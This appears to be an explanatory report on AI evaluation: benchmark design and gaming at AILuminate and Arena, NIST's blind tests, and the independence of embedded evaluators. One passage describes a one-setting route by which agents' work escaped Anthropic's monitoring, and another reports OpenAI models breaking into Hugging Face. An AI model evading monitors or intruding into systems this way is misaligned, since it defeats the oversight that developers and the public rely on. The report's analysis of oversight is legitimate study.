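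If it did, and the shops' contract required auditors to follow it, the auditor would run the 650 prompts five times and grade 3,250 answers. The same 17 prompts might produce unsafe answers in every run, or 85 prompts might each do so only once. Both patterns average 17 unsafe answers per run, or 2.6%. In the first case, the software company has 17 faults to find and fix. In the second, a shopper who asks a question that the assistant answered safely yesterday may get dangerous advice today.

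The consistency formula gives 1 for the first pattern and 0.92 for the second, a difference that a reader could easily overlook. A list of the prompts that failed, with the number of failures for each, would be more useful to the company. An auditor who can't collect 3,250 grades could repeat only the prompts about mixing chemicals, where one bad answer could do the most harm.

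## Benchmarks used for both product claims and research

The hardware chain could look up a published score for the model inside its assistant instead of paying an auditor to grade thousands of answers. Developers quote these scores to sell models, and researchers use them to measure progress. AILuminate, from the non-profit MLCommons, grades chatbots on safety. Arena ranks models by public vote. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, tests models on data that developers have never seen. The services differ most in what they keep secret and in who decides which scores the public sees.

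### AILuminate

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which measures how often a general-purpose chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to a single prompt from a malicious or vulnerable user. The prompts cover 12 hazard categories. Five involve physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm. Another five are non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, matter only in some products.

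Outside suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool. Each set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. Developers can ask for the practice set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons keeps the official set hidden and holds more prompts in reserve to replace any that models seem to have learned.

Several AI models grade the answers together, and people check a small sample. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their grades. A developer that knew could use the same models to filter its product's answers and get a perfect score even if the product weren't perfectly safe.

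The grade depends on the share of answers that break the rules, usually in comparison with a reference rate.

| Grade | Share of unacceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times the reference rate, but under 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

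To set the reference rate, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. Suppose this rate is 2% and a product gives unacceptable answers 2.4% of the time. The ratio is 1.2, so the grade is Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 1%, the same product's grade drops to Fair. MLCommons wants expectations to rise in this way, but a buyer whose contract requires a grade of Good should specify the benchmark's version, and a researcher comparing different years needs the percentages.

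Ghosh and colleagues tuned the graders to miss as few unacceptable answers as possible, so the graders wrongly flag many acceptable ones. The researchers expect this to have little effect on grades, because the reference models' scores have the same bias. But the bias doesn't cancel out when a product's rate is divided by the reference rate. Suppose the graders catch every unacceptable answer and wrongly flag 2% of the acceptable ones. A reference model with a true rate of 1% would score about 3%, and a product with a true rate of 4% would score about 5.9%. The ratio would fall from 4 to 2, turning a Poor into a Fair. A product with a true rate of 0.4% would drop from Very Good to Good, and no product could get an Excellent. The 2% is only an illustration, but any error of this kind pushes grades towards the middle.

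Hiding the official prompts doesn't fully prevent gaming. A developer could train on the practice set, which the same suppliers wrote in the same style, and do better on the official set without having seen it. MLCommons could catch a model that had memorised practice answers by comparing its scores on the two sets, but this check would miss a model that had learned to recognise the suppliers' style. MLCommons also tests some products through the developer's own servers, so the developer receives the hidden prompts and could keep them.

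MLCommons also sets rules to prevent some problems that secrecy can't. It forbids developers to tune a product to refuse the tested topics, because a chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade. If a company advertises a result, the product it sells must have the same weights, system instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Otherwise, buyers and researchers wouldn't know which product had received the score. A company that breaks the rules risks a permanent ban.

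### What AILuminate misses

The hardware chain would learn little about its main worry from a good grade. Most shoppers who ask about bleach want to clean a toilet, and are neither malicious nor vulnerable. In the specialised advice category, graders check whether an answer on health, law, money or elections carries a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. A chatbot could therefore give false medical advice and still pass by adding that the user should see a doctor.

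The benchmark's own team has made some of the most useful criticisms of it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they held no public comment period, that the standard follows American cultural norms and that a result's margin of error can span more than one grade. The prompts don't imitate an expert attacker, who would adapt to each refusal. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. The team also published a questionnaire about ways the benchmark could mislead people, including the risk that prompts may not reflect real use. The team listed three possible remedies for that risk, such as collecting prompts from real users, but MLCommons had adopted none of them.

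*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) presents BenchRisk, a method of scoring benchmarks by such weaknesses. More than 100 researchers and engineers had worked to fix the faults of AILuminate's predecessor, but people found many more in the following months. Messing found that the choice of AI grader caused much of the variation in AILuminate scores. This finding is harder for outsiders to follow up because MLCommons keeps its own graders secret.

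Industry plays a large part in running the benchmark. Large companies, small companies and academics share the seats on MLCommons's board. Google and Meta staff helped write the AILuminate paper, and MLCommons included both companies' models in its first results. Sponsors could also choose to have their products included. None of this shows that the grades favour anyone, but buyers can't assume that the listed products are a fair sample of the market.

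### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Visitors can ask anything, so Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak. However, Singh, Nan and colleagues, whose study of Arena caused a public dispute in 2025, found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

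Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players. Each model has a strength, and the chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two strengths. On the usual scale, a model's strength is 10^(rating/400), so 100 extra rating points make it about 1.78 times as strong. A model rated 1300 should beat one rated 1200 in 1.78/2.78, or 64%, of the votes that aren't ties. Arena chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Two models don't need to have been compared directly, provided that enough comparisons with other models connect them.

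Arena's ratings of older and newer models are comparable only if visitors keep asking for similar things. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that Arena retired in 2023 is rated on the older mix. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, retiring one of four models while the mix of tasks changed was enough to change the ranking.

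Chatbot Arena measures which answers visitors prefer, which aren't always the correct ones. A visitor who doesn't know that bleach and acid make chlorine may well vote for the friendlier of two wrong answers. The programmer Simon Willison describes Arena as the place for "vibes-based evaluation". In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), he adds that investors were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

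### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena under false names and then published the score of only one. Shortly before Meta released Llama 4, it had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard, while Google had 10 and university laboratories had none. The researchers identified the owners by asking the models who had made them, so a few attributions may be wrong.

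Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models rank below those of larger rivals on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed a Cohere model to visitors less often than competing models. Working for Cohere gave them a motive to find fault with Arena, but also data that outsiders lacked.

Like reporting the best of 20 prompts, publishing only the best of several scores raises the result even if every version is the same. Suppose a company submits identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200. Each copy's measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, so one copy may get 1193 and another 1212. If the company publishes only the highest, the average gain is:

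| Copies tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

A gain of 20 rating points raises a model's predicted win rate against an equally rated opponent only from 50% to 53%, but it can move the model up several places because the top models often have similar ratings.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap and that the gap is statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that sees both scores can publish the higher one. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so visitors probably did prefer one version to the other.

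The size of the advantage is harder to establish. The paper's simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on a spread the researchers chose. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is what identical copies would produce if each score had a standard error of about 5 points.

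Arena also argued that the gain disappears as new votes come in, which is right for the part that comes from luck. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 20 points too high and Arena pools them with 27,000 later ones, only about 2 points of the error remain. But the error is largest in the days after a launch, when journalists and customers pay the most attention. Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, the score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. A company that tested exactly 10 would avoid the label but still gain 15 points in the example above.

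New votes don't remove a gain that comes from real differences between versions. Arena doesn't object to such gains, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. For a buyer, this is a fair point if the developer sells the version that won, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it does. A researcher comparing two companies has a bigger problem, because one company's rating may be the best of 27 attempts while the other's comes from a single attempt, and the leaderboard doesn't show the difference.

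Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many versions as Arena had room for. Even if the policy applies equally to every company, it favours those with many versions to test, and testing more versions also gives them more data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%.

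That data can be valuable for training. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. With 70% Arena data instead of none, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a separate test of 500 prompts graded by an AI model. But those prompts come from Arena, and ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's own. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to this audience without making it more knowledgeable, but weaker evidence of how many places the model would rise in Arena's rankings.

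The researchers wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to a few private versions at a time, perhaps three. Arena replied that it publishes results only for models the public can use.

### From university project to company

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, funded at first by grants and donations, according to Bridge Middle East. By May 2025, a month after the dispute, it had become a company, and investors valued it at $600 million (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service in which developers and other businesses pay for an assessment by Arena's visitors. Customers also get samples of the underlying feedback, which they can use to verify the results (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

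Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by the end of June. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put the company's value at $3.1 billion in October.

Visitors to the site are still unpaid for their votes, and the public can still read the rankings for free. Arena earns its money from companies that want to know how their models compare, and some of those models are on the public leaderboard. This gives Arena a stronger reason to keep developers happy than a university project funded by grants had. But its revenue also depends on people trusting the leaderboard, which gives it a reason to be strict. Outsiders could better judge which reason matters more if Arena published how many private versions each company had tested.

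### NIST's blind tests

In AITE, a data provider gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can get, along with a useful task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model, and NIST runs it on the hidden data, so neither provider has to organise a test. NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled government information.

The programme started with three tasks. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the details:

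| Task | What the model does | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Reads an image of electrical measurements and judges whether it shows one dot, two or none | 641 |
| Genome variants | Checks whether software has correctly identified genetic variants in a small region | 10,000 |
| Public safety | Decides whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 |

NIST's *AITE Test Results* showed scores for one unnamed example model in August 2026. On the genome task, its average error rate was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.57. If the measure is a simple average of the two kinds of error, as its name suggests, random guessing would score 0.50, so the model did worse than chance. A company that could choose which scores to publish would be unlikely to publish this one.

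Under AITE's rules, a company couldn't choose which of its results to publish. NIST posts results for all submitted systems and names the organisations that submitted them. If a company submitted 27 versions of a system, readers should see all 27 scores and could allow for the possibility that the best one was partly luck. NIST (2026) also promises to publish measures of uncertainty with each score, according to its road map for the programme.

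Each score on a hidden test reveals a little about the test data. A company could keep revising and resubmitting a model, retaining the changes that helped, until it had tuned the model to data it had never seen. Publishing every result makes this visible but doesn't stop it. NIST could also limit how often a company may submit, or replace part of the data from time to time, as MLCommons plans to do with its reserve prompts.

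Publishing results also has a drawback, because participation is voluntary and a company that expects to do badly can stay away. The programme is too new to know whether the leading developers will take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to others, and that a result isn't an endorsement of a product. A seller can truthfully advertise a low error rate on NIST's genome task, but can't truthfully claim that NIST recommends its model for hospitals.

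### Letting outsiders run companies' private tests

AI companies also have private tests that nobody else can run. When a developer announces that its new model scored 80% on one of these, outsiders can't check the figure or find out how a rival's model would score. One proposal is for companies to give such tests to outside bodies, which would run them on many companies' models and publish the scores while keeping the questions secret.

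Researchers would get comparable results from tests that are expensive to build, and buyers would no longer depend on each seller's figures. An outside body could also read the questions and check the answer keys for errors. AITE's arrangement for data providers is already close to this, though NIST built it for specialised datasets, not for developers' in-house tests.

The company that wrote the test would have an advantage, because its engineers may have spent months improving their model on those questions, while its rivals would be seeing them for the first time. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, raised a similar concern. The outside body could report results separately for the models of the company that wrote the test, or add questions that company hasn't seen and compare scores on the old and new questions.

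Selection bias could also return if companies choose which tests to hand over. Suppose a company has 10 private tests on which its model is, on average, as good as a rival's. By chance or because of what its engineers chose to measure, the model will be ahead on some and behind on others. If the company hands over only the test that most favors its model, the outside body can run it correctly and still publish a misleading comparison. To prevent this, the outside body would need to know which tests the company had held back, or choose from the full list itself.

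Rivals may have doubts too. Unless they hand over copies of their models, the test questions have to pass through their servers, where the rivals could record them. Companies would probably be most willing to share tests they had nearly finished using. Those tests would be less useful for comparing the newest models but still good for studying older ones.

### Which features worked for both uses

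Keeping a benchmark's questions hidden but publishing a sample serves buyers and researchers about equally well. Buyers get a score that is harder to fake, and researchers can inspect the sample to see what the score means. Both also benefit from MLCommons's rule that the advertised product must match the tested one, and from NIST's policy of publishing every result. The drawbacks of NIST's policy fall mostly on developers, which may be why a commercial service has not adopted it.

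MLCommons keeps its graders secret, which protects the grade as a product claim but hinders research, because outsiders can't examine the part of the test that causes much of the error. It could reduce this harm by letting a few researchers study the graders under a confidentiality agreement that allows them to publish error rates. The five-step grades also favour product claims, because they are easy for buyers to read but leave out differences that researchers would want to measure.

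Private testing on Arena mostly helped developers, who got early feedback from real people and may have built better chatbots for their customers as a result. Researchers, however, could not tell how many scores were missing from the leaderboard. Arena could keep the benefit and remove most of the harm by still allowing private tests, but rating the released version only on votes cast after its release and stating how many versions the company had tried.

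## Evaluators' independence from the companies they assess

Arena sells assessments to some of the companies whose models it ranks, and in the hardware shops example, the software company hires its own auditor. Paying an evaluator gives a company some influence over the finding, but it may also have influence without paying. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

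### How a company can influence an evaluator

A company may be able to influence an evaluation's result just by choosing the evaluator. Suppose five firms could audit the shops' assistant and one of them has unusually lenient graders. The software company can get a better result by hiring that firm, even if everyone involved is honest. It can also choose when to commission the audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results.

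The company may also set the scope and the deadline. If it limits the audit to English, the auditor won't find unsafe answers in Spanish. A short deadline hurts the company under the one-sided rule used earlier, because that rule puts the burden of proof on the company. With time to grade only 200 answers instead of 650, the auditor could allow at most 4 unsafe ones, and an assistant with a true unsafe rate of 3% would pass about 28% of the time instead of 82%. But a short deadline helps the company if the evaluator's job is to look for a way past the filter, because an evaluator who runs out of time reports the same result as one who finds nothing because no attack exists.

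Evaluators may own shares in the company they assess or hope to work there. They may also need its computing power, since testing large models is expensive. In 2025 METR said it took no payment from AI companies but used free model access and computing credits from them. Such support can influence evaluators even if the company never threatens to withdraw it, because they know that next year's research depends on it.

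Finally, a company that controls publication can keep an unfavourable finding private, however independent the people who reached it.

An evaluator free of one of these influences may still be subject to the others. A charity that charges no fee may still depend on the company for access. A large consultancy may have little need for the fee but want to sell the company's products to its other clients. Anthropic now uses one evaluator of each kind.

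### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that test AI. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice for the network's launch event in San Diego, promised a new standard for independent evaluations. That standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), dates from December 2025. Its first author is Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI, the AI centre within NIST. Its conditions cover access, resources, freedom of analysis, transparency and recusal for shareholdings.

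Auditors need enough access to test the claim they are assessing. An auditor asked whether the shops' assistant is safe needs access to the finished assistant, including its filter. A demonstration run by the company's staff would not be enough. The next section covers how deep the access should go for different claims.

Time is one of the resources evaluators need. Kalkar and colleagues, citing AEF-1, describe developers who demand "razor-thin" turnaround times, too short for outsiders to reach a confident conclusion. An evaluator with full access for three days may learn less than one with modest access for a month.

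Freedom of analysis means that the evaluator chooses the methods and draws the conclusions. The software company could reasonably point out that a prompt mentions a product the shops don't sell. But if it could remove any prompt it disliked, the auditor would be measuring only the unsafe answers the company was willing to admit.

Transparency lets readers judge how far the other conditions held. A report should state who paid, what the evaluator could see and who could change the text. Disclosure takes little effort and an outsider can check at least part of it, though it doesn't remove a conflict of interest and some readers will ignore it.

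Recusal keeps people who own shares in a developer from assessing that developer. This is simple while the company is private and has few shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to list on the stock market. Once they do, almost anyone with a pension fund could own a tiny part of each, so a workable rule will need to exempt holdings below a set size or those held through broad funds.

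A company could satisfy all five conditions and still decide which evaluators to invite back the next year. AEF-1 is also voluntary, so an evaluator that insists on it may lose work to one that doesn't.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment within days, and Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

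Evaluators were interested but wary. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on an open letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum endorsed the idea but set its own minimum conditions. Charnock and colleagues summarise the Forum's conditions as requiring evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and payments that depend on the outcome.

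Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first new partner is hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial ties. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Accenture was already a business partner, since Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group nine months earlier, with a dedicated practice built around Claude and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

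Accenture's evaluation fees are probably a smaller problem than its consulting practice. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But a finding that Claude is unsafe would damage a product that thousands of Accenture's consultants help clients use. Accenture does know how businesses use AI, which is Anthropic's stated reason for choosing it, and a big firm can hire evaluators faster than a charity can.

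*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay Accenture, although it considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

METR came next, with the team whose access Anthropic announced on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who have company equipment and desks. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and was in early talks with several other organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and it also treats financial and operational dependence as threats to independence.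 METR meets these criteria better than Accenture does, at least financially.

### What embedding adds

METR's findings from its own attempt are the best argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. The monitoring covered only activity that other software had labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting that altered the label let an agent's work bypass the monitoring entirely. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed a different bug, which had left some agents' calls unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

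No benchmark would have revealed these faults, because they were in the company's systems and not in the model. An evaluator on the premises can also ask follow-up questions. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research then investigated at OpenAI's offices. They asked how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts. The visit was planned for two days but took six.

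Even so, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An evaluator may therefore work on site and still depend on the company for most of the evidence.

### The risk of dependence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

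The point about authority seems the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Charnock and colleagues add a comparison to the inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations at every nuclear power plant. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. Doing so would bring Anthropic bad publicity, but METR can't compel it to do anything.

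The point about social ties is fair but harder to act on. Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and most have worked with the companies, studied with their staff or applied to them for jobs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Those ties would, if anything, make them too harsh on developers. An evaluator could be too lenient on some questions and too harsh on others, and a rule about shareholdings would not detect either bias.

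Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that if evaluators usually work as guests in frontier laboratories, independent evaluation will come to mean whatever is useful to those laboratories, and companies like the hardware shops will get little from it.

Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and propose these safeguards against dependence:

- Rotation of staff between reviews, so that evaluators don't grow too familiar with the people they assess. New staff then have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.
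- A cooling-off period before an evaluator may join the developer or a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year. This makes evaluators harder to recruit.
- Regular review of the findings by colleagues who are not embedded, which is useful where the organisation is too small to rotate people.
- Disclosure of financial, professional and personal conflicts, with no payment that depends on the findings.
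- Detailed public reports at least every quarter.
- A named senior employee who must answer for the company's response, with serious or unresolved concerns going to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Most of these measures would help, but all of them depend on a contract that the developer is free not to renew. The board and the trust also belong to the company. Charnock and colleagues want especially serious concerns to reach a government body eventually, but acknowledge that this may be difficult to arrange while participation is voluntary. They also see an unfairness in voluntary schemes, because a company that gives evaluators access risks embarrassing findings and lawsuits that it could avoid by refusing.

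### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A few weeks later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the same story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators and that OpenAI defended cuts meant to protect confidential information.

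It is reasonable to fear that someone who spends a month inside a laboratory may learn which training methods worked and remember them after leaving. But Reuters describes two proposed precautions that would each weaken the evaluation. If company employees watch the evaluators work, staff may be less willing to speak frankly to the evaluators. If evaluators embedded at one company can't work at another at the same time, they can't easily compare the two, and they depend more on a single host.

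Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced METR's new access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto publication of METR's conclusions, though it can still require redactions.

METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its November assessment of research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it said the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

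These terms are looser than the ones Amodei had proposed. As Charnock and colleagues describe his proposal, a developer could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Even that could let a developer withhold a lot, since "commercially sensitive" could describe nearly everything about how a company trains its models. One of Reuters' sources said that the information a laboratory most wants to protect is often what an outsider needs to judge the risk.

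Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic has used redaction to hide bad news, and METR was able to publish its unfavourable *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). But a reader of a heavily redacted report has to trust METR's reading of the evidence and can't dispute it. This works for an audit, whose readers mostly want a conclusion from somebody they trust, but not well for research, because other researchers can't check the reasoning or build on it.

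OpenAI had similar rights over the Hugging Face investigation. It could redact anything non-public except an agreed description of the scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues recommend narrower rights, and want evaluators to state whether each report's redactions affect its conclusions. They also discuss exit clauses, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that the review had taken place. Such clauses might attract reluctant companies, but Charnock and colleagues conclude that guarantees against blocking should be a priority. That seems right, because companies would mostly block unfavourable reviews, and the published ones would then make the industry look safer than it is.

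### Why an assessor has reason to be lenient

An auditor whose client pays has a financial reason to be lenient when:

L × F > E × D

L is how much failing the product raises the auditor's chance of losing the client, and F is the profit from future work for that client. E is the chance that someone discovers an undeserved pass, and D is what the discovery would cost the auditor.

Suppose the shops' auditor expects $200,000 in profit from future audits for the software company, and a failing grade raises the chance that the company goes elsewhere by 40 percentage points. Failing the assistant then costs the auditor $80,000 on average. If an undeserved pass has a 5% chance of being discovered and would then cost the auditor $1 million, passing the assistant costs $50,000 on average, which is $30,000 less than failing it. If the chance of discovery doubled to 10%, failing the assistant would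 cost $20,000 less than passing it, even though the client would still be paying the auditor.

An auditor can be lenient without lying. They can choose among defensible confidence intervals, or classify a late review of a chlorine complaint as a minor failure. Auditors who want to keep a client may make several such choices in the client's favour and believe each one is right.

Credit ratings, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, are the best-known example of assessments paid for by those being assessed. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers. Moody's changed first and Standard & Poor's followed for corporate bonds in 1974, which allowed the economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's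 gave lower ratings. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was in bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or were of lower quality, as one would expect if the fees were the cause.

The consequences became serious when banks began to bundle mortgages into securities. A few banks brought the rating agencies a great deal of this business and could take it to a competitor. The commission that investigated the financial crisis for the US government found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The fees were one cause, but the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better, even though borrowers paid for those too.

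Ordinary bonds have many issuers and plenty of public accounts, so L is small and E is fairly large. Mortgage securities had few issuers and were hard for outsiders to analyse. Frontier AI companies are even fewer and more secretive, and an undeserved safety finding may go unnoticed for years because no harm has happened yet. An auditor of shop chatbots is in a better position, since it can have hundreds of clients and any customer can test the product.

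### Changing who pays and who chooses

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | An administrator, and agreement on what each company contributes | The contributors may control the fund together, or stop paying |
| Compulsory fees | A law and a body to collect the money | Companies may still choose their own evaluators |
| Assignment by a third body | Delay, and sometimes a poor match of skills | Pressure on the body that assigns |
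| Rotation | Repeated time spent learning the same systems | The company may choose a lenient successor |
| Ban on selling advice to clients | Lost income and perhaps fewer evaluators | Other commercial ties |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into. It considers charitable donations too small and unpredictable to support the field. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. Pooling the money separates each company's payment from the findings about it, but the Forum is the developers' industry body. If it also ran the fund, evaluators would have to please all the large developers instead of one. Kalkar and colleagues would have a separate administrator assign the evaluators and pay them for reaching agreed milestones, whatever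 they concluded.

Compulsory fees would stop companies from leaving when they disliked the results. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Companies on the stock market must fund the PCAOB, largely in proportion to their size, and it writes auditing rules and inspects audit firms. But each company still hires and pays its own auditor, through a committee of independent directors. In the formula, the PCAOB raises E and leaves L and F much as they were. An exact copy for AI would check the evaluators without changing who pays them, which could be worthwhile but is not the remedy people often have in mind.

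Assigning evaluators to companies removes most of the companies' leverage over them, because a company can't take its business elsewhere. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there with the state regulator. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether a model would deceive its developers, so rechecking an AI evaluator's work would take far more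 skill.

Rating agencies never had to accept such a system. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of the kind that had failed, but the final law only required a study, and the securities regulator never adopted the plan. Britain's financial regulator can use a version of the system, in which it appoints an outside expert to review a bank and the bank pays.

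The body that assigns evaluators also needs to be independent. A government agency is the obvious candidate, but political pressure could make assessments harsher on some companies and gentler on others. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the new name of CAISI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

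Auditor rotation rules can apply to individuals or to firms. American law requires the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years but lets the firm stay indefinitely. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. A frontier AI company that had to change evaluators every few years would soon run out of qualified ones.

An auditor that sells other services to the company it audits risks losing that income if they disagree over the accounts. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. Congress responded in 2002 by forbidding auditors to sell many other services to the companies they audit. The same rule might not cover Accenture, whose main business interest is in helping other companies use Anthropic's product. A rule for AI evaluators would need to cover income that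 depends on the developer's success, whoever pays it.

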